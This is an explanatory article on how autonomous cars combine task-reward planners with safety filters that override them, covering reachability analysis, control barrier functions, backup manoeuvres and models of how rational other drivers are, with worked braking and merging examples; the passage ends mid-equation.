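# Task reward and safety overrides in autonomous cars that model other drivers' rationality

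## The planner, the safety override and the assumed driver

An autonomous car has to reach its destination and avoid collisions, and engineers often divide these two jobs between separate pieces of software. The *planner* chooses how the car accelerates and steers to maximize *task reward*, a number that scores progress, comfort and other driving goals. (Some researchers instead minimize cost, which is the same number with its sign reversed.) The *safety filter* checks the planner's choice before the car acts on it. If that choice could bring the car to a point where a collision becomes unavoidable, the filter substitutes a safe action, often an abrupt one such as hard braking. Each such substitution is called an *override*.

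*Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on computer assistance for racing drivers, defines a safety filter as a supervisory scheme that continuously monitors a system and adjusts its planned actions when necessary to prevent catastrophic failure. Other papers call this a shield or a safety monitor.

A planner can account for safety to some extent by itself, for example through a penalty for coming too close to another car. But Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, point out that a planner that weighs outcomes by their probability can still fail when a person does something improbable. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, observe that a planner that learns from data can also leave the conditions it was trained in without any sign of this in its actions. A safety filter that works whatever the planner proposes addresses both problems,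 but it makes its own assumptions, and in traffic many of these are about other drivers.

### A merge in front of a human driver

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studies an autonomous car merging into a roundabout in front of a human-driven car. The autonomous car's planner works out a short sequence of accelerations and steering movements, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the two cars' new positions. Merging ahead earns more reward than waiting, but it is a good idea only if the other driver makes room.

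Drivers often settle who goes first between themselves, and in fairly predictable ways. Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026), in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, analysed data from pairs of people in a driving simulator who approached a merge point with no right of way and could control only their acceleration. Across 962 trials that ended without a collision, drivers were more likely to go first the further ahead they were on course to be at the merge point. For the same projected lead, the faster driver was less likely to go first, presumably because the faster car still had more road to cover. The gap between the cars at the merge averaged 3.85 metres, and 2.83% of trials ended in a collision. The simulator was simplified and showed the cars from above, so this collision rate can't be applied to real roads, but it does show that two attentive people can misread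 each other. A planner that knows the positions and speeds of both cars can make a decent guess at who will yield, but it will sometimes be wrong.

### Two assumptions about one driver

The planner needs to predict what the driver will probably do. In Tian and colleagues' system, it treats the human as a follower, someone who responds to the move the autonomous car commits to. If the car pulls in, the planner predicts that the driver will slow down, since the modelled driver also wants to avoid a crash. The modelled driver is *noisily rational*, which means they pick better actions more often but not always, and a rationality parameter sets how often.

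The filter relies on *control bounds*, the range of acceleration and steering that it assumes the driver could use. It uses these bounds to derive an *unsafe set*, the states from which the autonomous car cannot guarantee avoiding a collision, and takes over at the edge of that set. A *worst-case filter* has the widest possible bounds, so it guards against everything the human's car could physically do, including accelerating straight at the autonomous car.

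These assumptions can conflict without either being wrong. Suppose drivers in this position brake nineteen times out of twenty. That is often enough to justify attempting the merge, but not to guarantee that nobody will crash. The planner therefore proposes the merge because the driver will probably brake, and the worst-case filter blocks it because the driver might not. Hu and colleagues report that a planner with no information about the filter keeps choosing efficient manoeuvres that the filter will not let the car complete, so the car carries out inefficient ones that the planner never took into account.

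### Four ways the merge can go

In the simplest case, the driver yields and the filter does nothing. The car merges without delay and earns the reward the planner expected. Nobody is hurt, partly because the driver made room.

If the driver is just as willing to yield but the filter steps in, the car brakes or abandons the merge. There would have been no collision anyway, so the car loses progress and comfort without any gain in safety. Overriding in situations that were in fact safe is called *conservatism*. In a simulated example from Tian and colleagues, a worst-case filter makes the car break off its merge in front of a driver who was cooperating. This kind of error is hard to spot on a real road, because once the car has backed off, nobody finds out what the driver would have done.

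If the driver does not yield and the filter intervenes, the car earns less reward than the planner predicted, but the override serves its purpose of keeping the car safe. The manoeuvre may look exactly like a needless override, made when the driver would have yielded. The two cases differ in the driver's behaviour, which the filter could not determine when it had to act.

In the remaining case, the driver does not yield and the filter does not intervene. This may be harmless, because the planner replans at every step and may detect that the driver is not slowing, then merge behind the driver while there is still plenty of space. The case is dangerous when the control bounds are too narrow. If they exclude the possibility that the driver will keep going at full speed, the filter classifies an unsafe merge as safe, and by the time it intervenes there may be no safe action left.

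A filter's guarantee lasts only as long as its assumptions hold. Borquez and Fisac showed this with a simulated racing car whose filter made assumptions about tyre grip rather than another driver. At the expected grip, the car crashed in 45 of 60 laps with the planner alone and never crashed with either a cautious or a permissive filter setting. The cautious setting took 31.4 seconds a lap and the permissive one 30.4. When they reduced the grip without adjusting the filter, the car crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the permissive setting and in none with the cautious one. The wide control bounds at a merge are like the cautious setting, in that they are unnecessary when the other driver behaves as expected but provide a safety margin when the driver does not.

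### Measuring the result

Researchers use four main measures to compare planners and filters. The *collision rate* is the share of drives in which the cars hit each other. The *override rate* is how often the filter acts during a drive, and researchers report it in different units. Hu and colleagues give the percentage of time steps under the filter's control. Tian and colleagues define it as an average number of time steps per drive, although they seem to treat the figures as percentages in their discussion. Comparing override rates across papers is therefore unwise.

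Task reward therefore means the total over the actual drive, including any overrides, rather than the total predicted during planning. The *change in reward* is the percentage difference between two systems that start from the same situation. The baseline may be another filter, as in Tian and colleagues' work, or another planner behind the same filter, as in Hu and colleagues' work. A reward scale also has no natural zero, so a car with 20% more reward is not necessarily 20% faster or more comfortable.

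Of the four, the override rate is the easiest to misread, because a low rate can mean either that the planner rarely gets into dangerous situations or that the filter fails to detect them. Tian and colleagues tested a simulated driver who ignored the autonomous car and held the controls constant, as a distracted person might. One version of their filter relied entirely on its model of the driver, and had an override rate of 11.3 and a collision rate of 25%. The version that checked how well the model fitted the driver had an override rate of 41.7 and no collisions. It also earned about 9% more reward, because it detected the problem early and took evasive action. These simulations are small (the main comparisons use 20 interactions per condition), but the direction of the result is clear.

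In an experiment outside driving, several of these measures changed at once. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026), a planner steered a simulated ball through a maze containing a movable block. A safety filter braked the ball when it classified an action as unsafe. All but one of the filters used a compressed encoding of camera images, and the encodings differed in how well they preserved the block's position.

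| Filter | Runs with braking | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Uses the planner's own image encoding | 79% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Uses an encoding trained for planning and safety together | 81% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Uses a separate encoding trained for safety | 57% | 72% | 6% | 1% |
| Receives the true positions | 50% | 74% | 3% | 0% |

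Without a filter, the override rate is zero and almost half the runs end in a contact. The two filters that brake most prevent nearly all contacts, but they stop the ball before it reaches most of its goals. Their encodings keep little or no information about the block's position, so the filters cannot distinguish safe scenes from dangerous ones and have to brake in both. A filter at a merge has much the same problem if it cannot tell whether another driver is making room. Even the filter with the true positions brakes in half of the runs, so a filter can perform well with a fairly high override rate.

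A low override rate can also come from a timid planner. A car that never tries to merge onto the roundabout will have no overrides and most likely no collisions, but it will fail at its task.

### The frozen robot

Roboticists call this failure the frozen (or freezing) robot problem. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described it for robots moving through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours, even though a way through usually exists.

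*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that the root of the robot's difficulty is that it treats people's paths as fixed, rather than that it predicts them poorly. Even if the robot knew exactly which path every person would take, each additional person would use up more of the limited floor area, so its best route would get steadily worse. In a dense enough crowd, it would have no route at all. Uncertainty adds to the problem, because if the robot cannot tell where each person is going, the region each might occupy grows until it fills the room. People get through such crowds because they do not treat each other's paths as fixed. A group walking shoulder to shoulder will open up for someone coming the other way, but a robot that does not expect this will try to go round the whole group.

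Trautman tested the idea over 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. At densities close to one person per square metre, a planner that expected people to cooperate did about as well as a human operator steering the robot remotely. A planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Freezing is therefore not reliably safe, since a robot that finds no way forward may swerve into a more dangerous spot.

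Drivers adjust to each other, and in heavy traffic a merging car may not find a gap until somebody makes one. A car that expects no cooperation will wait for a gap that already exists. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) found that planning to stay out of other drivers' way tends to make a car defensive and hard to read. Their alternative planner predicts how the human will respond to the car's own movements. A poster for the paper compares the two approaches at a merge. The car that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind, while the car that expects the human to brake merges ahead.

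Changing the planner is not enough if the filter still assumes the driver won't cooperate. Even if the planner correctly predicts that the driver will make room, the filter will stop the car before the driver can do so. When Tian and colleagues gave their filter a model of a driver who ignores the autonomous car, the filter overrode the planner nearly as often as a worst-case filter did, although the simulated driver was cooperative.

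This can matter even when the car doesn't stop completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the idea to any robot that moves at the wrong pace for the people around it, such as an autonomous car creeping across an intersection. It also includes the opposite error, in which a robot pushes in too fast.

The obvious fix risks that second error. Trautman warns that a robot which assumes everyone will give way is obnoxious and potentially dangerous, because it plans as though it controlled the crowd. He prefers to model the robot as a member of the crowd that makes room and expects others to do the same, and to correct that expectation through observation. As the robot gets closer to someone who isn't moving aside, the evidence eventually outweighs the initial assumption, and the robot goes around. A merging car has less time for this than a robot in a cafeteria, and it may already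 be partly in the other driver's lane by the time it detects that the driver isn't yielding.

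## How a safety filter decides to override the planner

To decide when to override the planner, the filter calculates how much room the autonomous car needs in case the other driver does the worst thing the control bounds allow. The calculation is easiest to understand when one car is behind another in a single lane.

### A braking example

Suppose the autonomous car is following a human driver, and both are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). When the human brakes, the autonomous car continues at constant speed for 0.5 s while its sensors and brakes respond, then brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, how big must the gap be when the human starts to brake?

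A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops after *v*²/(2*a*) metres. The autonomous car travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before it brakes and 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m while braking, or 43.3 m in total. If the human can brake at 8 m/s², the human's car stops after 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m, so the gap must be at least 43.3 − 25 = 18.3 m. If the human can brake at only 6 m/s², both cars need 33.3 m to brake, so the gap only has to cover the 10 m that the autonomous car travels before it brakes.

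If the human brakes at 4 m/s², the cars come closest while both are still moving, so subtracting stopping distances no longer gives the gap they need. The human's car takes 50 m to stop, and the subtraction gives −6.7 m, as if the cars needed no gap at all. The human slows first, so the autonomous car gains on the human until its harder braking makes the two speeds equal. After *t* seconds the speeds are 20 − 4*t* and 20 − 6(*t* − 0.5), which are equal at *t* = 1.5. By then the human has travelled 20 × 1.5 − ½ × 4 × 1.5² = 25.5 m and the autonomous car 20 × 1.5 − ½ × 6 × 1² = 27 m. The gap has shrunk by 1.5 m, and it grows from then on.

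| Assumed braking by the human | When the cars are closest | Human's car has travelled | Autonomous car has travelled | Gap needed | Spare distance if the gap is 12 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | Both stopped | 25.0 m | 43.3 m | 18.3 m | −6.3 m |
| 6 m/s² | Both stopped | 33.3 m | 43.3 m | 10.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | After 1.5 s | 25.5 m | 27.0 m | 1.5 m | 10.5 m |

The filter begins to override the planner when the gap falls below the gap needed. If the planner sets a following gap of 12 m, a filter that assumes the human may brake at up to 8 m/s² will override it, and a filter that assumes 6 or 4 m/s² will not. The rows differ only in the assumed limit on the human's braking, which changes the gap at which overrides begin by almost 17 m.

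### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

In the braking example, each driver has only one action, but at a merge both cars can steer as well as brake, and the best response to a swerve depends on when the swerve happens. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, the method behind Tian and colleagues' filter, extends the calculation to every combination of movements.

The safety filter starts from a *state*, x, which lists everything about the two cars that matters for a collision. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) uses seven numbers: the human car's position (two numbers) and heading relative to the autonomous car, the human car's speed, and the autonomous car's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. The *joint dynamics*, dx/dt = f(x, u, d), describe how the state changes when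 the autonomous car applies control u and the human applies control d.

The *collision set* contains the states in which the two cars touch or overlap. A function ℓ(x) gives the distance between the cars' outlines and is negative when they overlap, so the collision set is every state where ℓ(x) ≤ 0.

The method then treats the encounter as a *zero-sum game* in which the autonomous car chooses its controls to maximize the smallest future distance between the cars, and the human driver chooses theirs to minimize it. Few drivers behave like this, but a car that can escape a driver who is trying to hit it can also escape any other driver with the same control bounds.

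The *value function*, V(x, τ), is the smallest distance the cars will reach between time τ and the end of the time horizon if both sides play this game perfectly. In the braking example it corresponds to the spare distance in the last column of the table. A computer calculates it backwards. At the end of the horizon no time is left, so V is simply the current distance ℓ(x). One step earlier, V is either the current distance or the value after one more step of best play, whichever is smaller. Repeating this step covers the whole horizon. In continuous time, Tian and colleagues write the rule as

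min { ∂V/∂τ + H, ℓ(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, 0) = ℓ(x)

where H is the *Hamiltonian*:

H(x, τ, ∇V) = max over u in U, min over d in D, of ∇V(x, τ) · f(x, u, d)

The symbols mean the following:

- τ is time, which runs from −T at the start of the horizon to 0 at its end.
- U is the set of controls available to the autonomous car.
- D is the set of controls available to the human, in other words the control bounds.
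- f(x, u, d) is the rate at which each number in the state changes.
- ∇V is the gradient of V, which gives the effect on V of a small change in each number in the state.
- The dot multiplies each of these effects by the matching rate of change and adds up the results, which gives the speed at which V rises or falls as the cars move.

The minimum over d picks the human action that lowers V fastest, and the maximum over u picks the car's best reply. In the rule above, the term ℓ(x) − V keeps V from exceeding the current distance, since the smallest distance over the horizon cannot be larger than the distance now. Wherever V is below the current distance, the other term must be zero, so V stays constant when both sides act optimally.

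In the braking example, without the reaction delay and with a human who can brake at 8 m/s², V equals the gap plus the human's speed squared over 16, minus the autonomous car's speed squared over 12. When both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, each 1 m/s drop in the human's speed lowers V by 2.5 m, so the human braking at 8 m/s² lowers V by 20 m every second. Each 1 m/s drop in the autonomous car's speed raises V by 3.33 m, so the autonomous car braking at 6 m/s² raises V by 20 m every second. The two effects cancel, so H is zero. If the autonomous car keeps its speed instead, V falls by 20 m every second, which uses up 2 m of spare distance in a tenth of a second.

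The unsafe set, called the backward reachable tube, is then all the states with V ≤ 0. Its shape depends on the cars' speeds. Leung and colleagues show that when the autonomous car is faster, the area behind the human's car is unsafe, because the human might brake abruptly. When the human is faster, the area in front of the human's car is unsafe, because the autonomous car may not get out of the way in time.

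The backward calculation marks fewer states as unsafe than *forward reachability*, a simpler method that maps everywhere the human's car could go and keeps the autonomous car out of that area. The area grows quickly with time, and forward reachability doesn't account for the autonomous car's ability to see what the human does and react, as the backward calculation does.

The drawback is that calculating V takes a lot of computation. Leung and colleagues calculated it at about ten million combinations of the seven numbers, which took around 70 hours on an eight-core processor. This is done before the car drives, so on the road the filter only looks up V for the current state, which is almost instant. An eighth number with nine possible values would make the table nine times as large, so researchers keep their models of cars simple or train a neural network to approximate V.

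With V in hand, the simplest filter is a switch:

- If V(x) > 0, the car carries out the planner's action.
- If V(x) ≤ 0, the car carries out the control u that achieves the maximum in H.

Under this rule, the filter does not interfere with the planner until the last moment at which an escape is certain. The rule can also make overrides harsh, because the control that raises V fastest is usually an extreme one, such as full braking or full steering, and the filter chooses it without regard to the planner's intended path.

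### Control barrier functions

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a filter as having a monitor that measures risk, a fallback that keeps the car safe, and an intervention mechanism that determines when and how the fallback applies. The hard switch is the bluntest such mechanism, and a *control barrier function* allows a gentler one.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, start with a function h(x) that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. The car may only use controls that satisfy the inequality

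dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that is zero at h = 0 and increases with h. The inequality limits how fast the car can use up its safety margin, and the limit tightens as the margin shrinks. Suppose h is the spare distance from the braking example and α(h) is 0.5h. With 8 m to spare, the margin may shrink by up to 4 m per second. With 2 m to spare it may shrink by 1 m per second, and with nothing to spare it may not shrink at all. Earlier versions of the method did not let h fall anywhere, which would have stopped a car from closing up on the one in front even on an empty motorway.

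At each moment, the filter finds the control closest to the planner's choice that satisfies the inequality. If the planner's choice already satisfies it, the filter leaves that choice unchanged. Otherwise the filter might reduce the acceleration slightly, and it would need to brake hard only close to the boundary. For many vehicle models, finding this control is a *quadratic program*, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Ames and colleagues applied the idea to adaptive cruise control, where the car departs from its target speed whenever that speed conflicts with a safe following distance.

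The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) contrast this approach with filters built directly on a safe set, which typically intervene only at the set's edge. They combine the two approaches so that engineers can set the strength of intervention with one parameter.

Finding a suitable h is the hard part. The gap alone is not enough, because a car 1 m behind a stationary vehicle and approaching at 20 m/s still has a positive gap but cannot stop in time. The value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability accounts for braking limits, and it can serve as h if it is smooth enough.

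Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, tested this combination on a full-size car, using a neural network to approximate V. A professional driver tried to leave a marked course. The filter changed the driver's commands 99% of the time when V was near zero, but 15% of the time in the safest tenth of states. Near the boundary, it often steered in the opposite direction from the driver.

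### How abrupt and gradual overrides feel

*Safety with Agency* compares the two kinds of intervention with human drivers in a racing simulator. The 83 participants first drove for five minutes without help. In a second, ten-minute session, 29 drove with a hard switch, 29 with a gradual filter based on a barrier function, and 25 without assistance. Both filters used the same learned value function, so they differed only in how they intervened. Participants knew they might receive help from an AI system, but not what kind.

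The gradual filter was active for more of the driving time than the hard switch (30.3% against 19.7%), but it changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305). Each control runs from −1 to 1. Drivers with the gradual filter reported feeling more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied. Drivers with the hard switch felt less in control and found the drive less smooth than in their own unassisted session. The two filters did not differ significantly in crashes or in how often the car left the track.

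People preferred the filter that intervened more often, which is another reason not to judge a filter by its override rate alone. The study tested drivers whose own commands the software changed, in a simulator that did not move. Passengers in an autonomous car don't give driving commands, but they would feel jerks, and the hard switch also produced significantly more of those in the study.

### Simulating a backup manoeuvre

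Some filters have a predefined escape maneuver, such as braking to a stop or moving into an empty lane, and simulate it to check that it will still work. This avoids calculating a value function in advance. The braking example works this way, with braking in lane as the only escape maneuver.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions. *Model predictive shielding* simulates the planner's action for one short interval, followed by the backup manoeuvre. If the simulated car stays safe throughout and ends somewhere it can remain safe, the planner keeps control for that interval. Otherwise the car starts the backup manoeuvre. *Backup control barrier functions* use the simulated backup to define h and make the smallest change to the planner's action that satisfies the inequality. *Gatekeeper* looks for the longest time the planner could continue before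 the car would have to switch to the backup, and leaves the planner in charge if any such time exists.

The difference matters when the backup manoeuvre is temporarily blocked. In one simulation, a car drives along a clear motorway lane with another vehicle moving in the next lane and an empty lane beyond it. The backup is to change into the empty lane. At some points the vehicle in between makes an immediate lane change unsafe, but a later one would be safe. Shielding checks only the immediate change, so it can override the planner when the car is in no danger. Over five trials, the planner kept control for 60.8% of the time with the backup barrier function, 67.5% with shielding and 100% with gatekeeper.

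In a second simulation, a robot had to get down a narrow corridor that an obstacle repeatedly swept through. Its only refuge was a pocket at the side. With shielding or the backup barrier function, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal, much like the frozen robot. With gatekeeper, it waited for the obstacle to pass once, then left the pocket and got through.

All of these filters depend on the quality of the backup and on the prediction they simulate. Gatekeeper's advantage comes from looking further ahead. In the motorway test, it simulated up to six seconds of the planner's driving plus three seconds of backup. That is reasonable for an obstacle with known motion, but a human driver can do many different things in nine seconds, and a simulation that follows one predicted path will miss most of them. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability needs much more computation because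 it covers every path within the control bounds.

### Swapping lanes with a full-size car

Leung and colleagues tested a reachability filter on a full-size experimental car at Stanford University. Two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a limited distance, as cars do where traffic joins and leaves a motorway. They scaled the average speed down from 28 m/s to about 8 m/s. For safety, the human drove a virtual car with a joystick, and the autonomous car received the virtual car's exact position. The human sometimes drove carelessly and swerved straight at the autonomous car.

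The planner updated its intended path about three times a second, using a probabilistic model of the human. A faster controller turned this path into steering and acceleration 100 times a second. The researchers compared three versions of that controller:

- The first followed the planner's path and had no filter.
- The second made a hard switch to the best escape when V became small.
- The third added a constraint when V fell to 0.05 or below. From then on it could use only controls that would keep V from falling further, whatever the human did, and among these it chose the ones that best followed the planner's path.

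The constraint works because there is usually more than one safe control near the boundary. The car may be able to either brake gently or steer a little and still have a way to avoid a collision, so the choice between them can depend on the planner's goals.

Without a filter, the car did not react when the human drove into its path. With the hard switch, it swerved far outside its lane, while with the constraint, it braked and swerved much less. The researchers scored safety by how far and for how long V was negative, and efficiency by how little acceleration the car experienced. The constraint came close to the hard switch on safety and close to the unfiltered controller on efficiency.

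In another simulation, a controller without the reachability constraint assumed that the human would keep the same speed and heading. When the human curved into the car's lane, the car could no longer avoid a collision. With the constraint, the car avoided both the human and a wall at the side of the road.

But V fell below zero in every test, even with the hard switch, which should be impossible if the theory applies. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2018) had already reported this in an earlier version of the work, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks*, and traced it to the model of the car. The calculation of V assumed the steering could jump to any angle, while the real car took about two seconds to turn its wheels from one limit to the other. In one test V dropped from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. A value of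 −0.3 means a perfectly hostile driver could have forced the cars to overlap by 30 cm. The human drivers were careless but not perfectly hostile, and the car still avoided them.

An earlier trigger would not have solved the problem. The constraint would have had to start at a V above 0.5 to give the steering enough time, but V was already about 0.5 when the cars were driving normally side by side. The filter would have pushed the car out of its lane at the start, and the car could not have completed the swap even with a cooperative driver.

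Besides being too permissive about the autonomous car, the filter's model was too pessimistic about the human, whose simulated car could change direction instantly. As a result, the autonomous car could swerve when the human stayed in lane but drifted slightly towards it.

In a further test, the human steered a one-tenth-scale model car, and the autonomous car tracked it with laser sensors at about 4 m/s. The autonomous car again swerved gently out of the way, and V again dipped briefly below zero. These results are encouraging for a first trial on real hardware, but they don't show that the filter would work with two full-size cars at motorway speed.

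### What the guarantee requires

A reachability filter guarantees that the cars will not collide as long as four conditions hold.

The filter needs an accurate model of the cars. Besides steering, grip is an obvious weak point in the model, and Sahin and colleagues used simulations to measure the effect of errors in its value. A filter with the right value for the friction between tyres and road kept the car on the track in every run. An error of about 0.10 in the friction coefficient did no harm, but an error of 0.20 in either direction made the car leave the track in at least 40% of runs at normal grip. On a slippery surface, overestimating grip made the car leave the track in 73% of runs, and underestimating it did so in 17%. A real car with the filter never left the course, but the researchers tested only errors that had been harmless in simulation.

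The sensors must also be accurate. Tian and colleagues assume that the filter always has the exact state of both cars. In the braking example, suppose the sensors measure the human's speed as 20 m/s when it is actually 19 m/s. If the human brakes at 8 m/s², they stop after 22.6 m instead of 25 m, so the gap needed is 20.8 m, and a filter that starts overriding at 18.3 m acts too late.

The filter can guarantee that the car avoids a collision only if the car starts outside the unsafe set. If another driver cuts in 12 m ahead and can brake at 8 m/s², the autonomous car in the example already has a margin of −6.3 m, so the filter can still brake but without that guarantee. Leung and colleagues suggest that V should then measure how severe a collision would be, so that the car would at least choose a slower or more glancing impact. They doubt that absolute safety is realistic on a crowded road.

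Finally, even a worst-case filter needs the human to stay within assumed control bounds. Leung and colleagues gave the human's car the same limits on power, steering and grip as the autonomous car. If the human's car can accelerate harder or go faster than the autonomous car, the unsafe set may keep growing as the time horizon lengthens, and the guarantee then covers only a fixed period.

Bounds that are too narrow can lead to a collision, as in the braking example. Lowering the assumed limit on the human's braking from 8 to 6 m/s² lets the planner follow at 10 m. If the human then brakes at 8 m/s², the autonomous car reacts after half a second and brakes as hard as the example allows, but still hits the human's car 2.1 seconds after the human began to brake, at a relative speed of about 7 m/s.

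## How planners model another driver's rationality

To decide whether to attempt a merge, the planner has to estimate how likely the human driver is to yield. Many planners do this by assuming the driver has goals, such as making progress and avoiding a crash, and some degree of skill at choosing actions that serve them.

### The Boltzmann model

The *Boltzmann model* makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × its value), where β is the rationality parameter. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, write it as

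P(u | x) = exp(β Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′))

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the current state, and u is the action whose probability the planner wants.
- Q(x, u) is the value of the action, meaning the total reward the person can expect from taking it now and acting well afterwards.
- The sum runs over every available action u′, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
- β is zero or more. At zero all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain.

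Suppose the autonomous car starts to pull in, and the human driver can either yield or keep going. If yielding is worth one unit more to the driver, the formula gives the probability of yielding as 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). This is 0.52 for β = 0.1 and 0.73 for β = 1. For β = 20, the driver fails to yield about twice in a billion encounters, which is far more reliable than any real driver.

Now suppose the car's reward for merging is 1 if the driver yields and −2 if the driver keeps going, because the car then has to brake hard and drop back. The reward for waiting is 0. If the driver yields with probability *p*, the expected reward for merging is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2.

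| β | Probability of yielding | Expected reward for merging | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | −0.43 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.19 | Merge |
| 20 | Nearly 1 | 1.00 | Merge |

The choice switches when *p* reaches two thirds, at β ≈ 0.69. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) uses the same two steps for cars that cut in, first calculating the probability that the other driver yields and then the expected value of cutting in. A worst-case filter ignores β, so it may still block the merge.

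β has no meaning without the reward it multiplies. If a researcher doubles every reward and halves β, the predictions stay the same, so a β of 5 in one paper may describe a more random driver than a β of 2 in another. The list of actions matters too. If the planner splits "keep going" into three actions, each worth one unit less than yielding, the probability of yielding at β = 1 drops from 0.73 to 0.48, although nothing about the driver has changed.

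### Learning what drivers want

One way to predict drivers without using rewards is *behaviour cloning*, in which a program learns to output the action that a recorded driver took in each situation. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the simplest and most common form of imitation learning.

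Researchers usually obtain the Boltzmann model's reward by *inverse reinforcement learning*. They write the reward as a weighted sum of things drivers might care about, such as speed, smoothness and distance from other cars. A program then adjusts the weights to make the recorded driving as probable as possible under the model.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also learns reward weights from recorded traffic. It models drivers turning left across oncoming traffic and the drivers coming the other way. The reward combines safety, the time needed to reach the exit lane, and traffic rules. The safety part is higher when the cars have more time before they reach the point where their paths cross, and when the gap between their arrival times is larger. A neural network learns the weights and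 lets the rationality parameter vary with the situation instead of fixing it in advance.

In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted ten numbers to each driver, including a preferred speed, a delay in perceiving other cars and the weight the driver puts on avoiding conflicts. They simulated each encounter repeatedly, adjusting the numbers until the simulated cars' positions were close to those of the real cars. After fitting, the average position error was 1.00 m for 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C.

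Even so, the recordings provided little evidence of how hard drivers try to avoid conflicts. For 71% of the drivers tested, changing the model's weight on avoiding conflicts made no appreciable difference to the fit, because drivers in the recordings rarely came close enough to each other for it to matter. In 93 simulated encounters with much tighter timing, raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 cut the share that ended in a collision from 43% to 12%. A planner that merges in front of someone relies on that person's willingness to avoid a collision, and ordinary traffic data may contain very little information about it.

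### Leaders and followers

The merging example is a *Stackelberg game*, in which the leader (here, the car) commits first and the follower (the driver) responds. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) illustrates this with a lane change. The autonomous car either stays in its lane or merges, and the human driver sees this and then speeds up or slows down. To plan as the leader, the car predicts the driver's response to each of its own options and picks the option with the best result. A less rational follower is one whose response is more random.

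The driver's preferred action can depend on who commits first. Suppose a driver who keeps going gains 1 unit if the car waits and loses 1 if it merges, while a driver who yields gets 0 either way. If the car commits first to merging, yielding is worth one unit more than keeping going, as before, so at β = 1 the driver yields with probability 0.73. If the driver commits first, the car's best reply to keeping going is to wait, which gives the driver 1, and its best reply to yielding is to merge, which gives the driver 0. Keeping going is then worth one unit more, and the probability of yielding falls to 0.27.

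At β = 20, the same driver almost always yields as a follower and almost never as a leader, and both behaviours are equally rational. Getting the driver's role wrong is therefore more serious than a moderate error in β, because a planner that mistakes a highly rational leader for a follower will wrongly predict with near certainty that the driver is about to yield.

### Level-k reasoning

*Level-k* models limit how many steps drivers reason about each other. A level-0 driver doesn't think about the other driver's reasoning. A level-1 driver picks the best reply to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver picks the best reply to a level-1 driver, and so on. In these models, a less rational driver reasons through fewer steps but doesn't necessarily act randomly.

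Early versions had level-0 players choose at random. Sarkar and Czarnecki consider that unrealistic for driving, so their level-0 drivers follow a simple rule, with some random error. An optimistic driver picks the action with the best possible outcome, and a cautious driver picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the merging example, the optimistic driver keeps going and the cautious driver yields.

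A level-1 driver who expects the car to be an optimist expects it to merge, and so yields. A level-2 driver expects the car to have reasoned this way and to wait, and so keeps going. More reasoning therefore does not make a driver steadily more likely to yield. *Quantal level-k* models combine the two ideas by assuming that drivers reason through a limited number of steps and then choose between actions with Boltzmann probabilities.

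### Quantal response equilibrium

If both drivers choose at the same time, neither can reply to the other's move. The standard solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices in which each is the best reply to the other. A *quantal response equilibrium* replaces the best replies with Boltzmann probabilities. Each driver's probabilities depend on the other's, and at equilibrium the two sets are consistent with each other.

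Let *y* be the probability that the driver yields and *m* the probability that the car merges. Keeping going then earns the driver 1 − 2*m* on average, and merging earns the car 3*y* − 2. With the same β for both, the equilibrium satisfies

y = 1 / (1 + exp(β(1 − 2m))) and m = 1 / (1 + exp(β(2 − 3y)))

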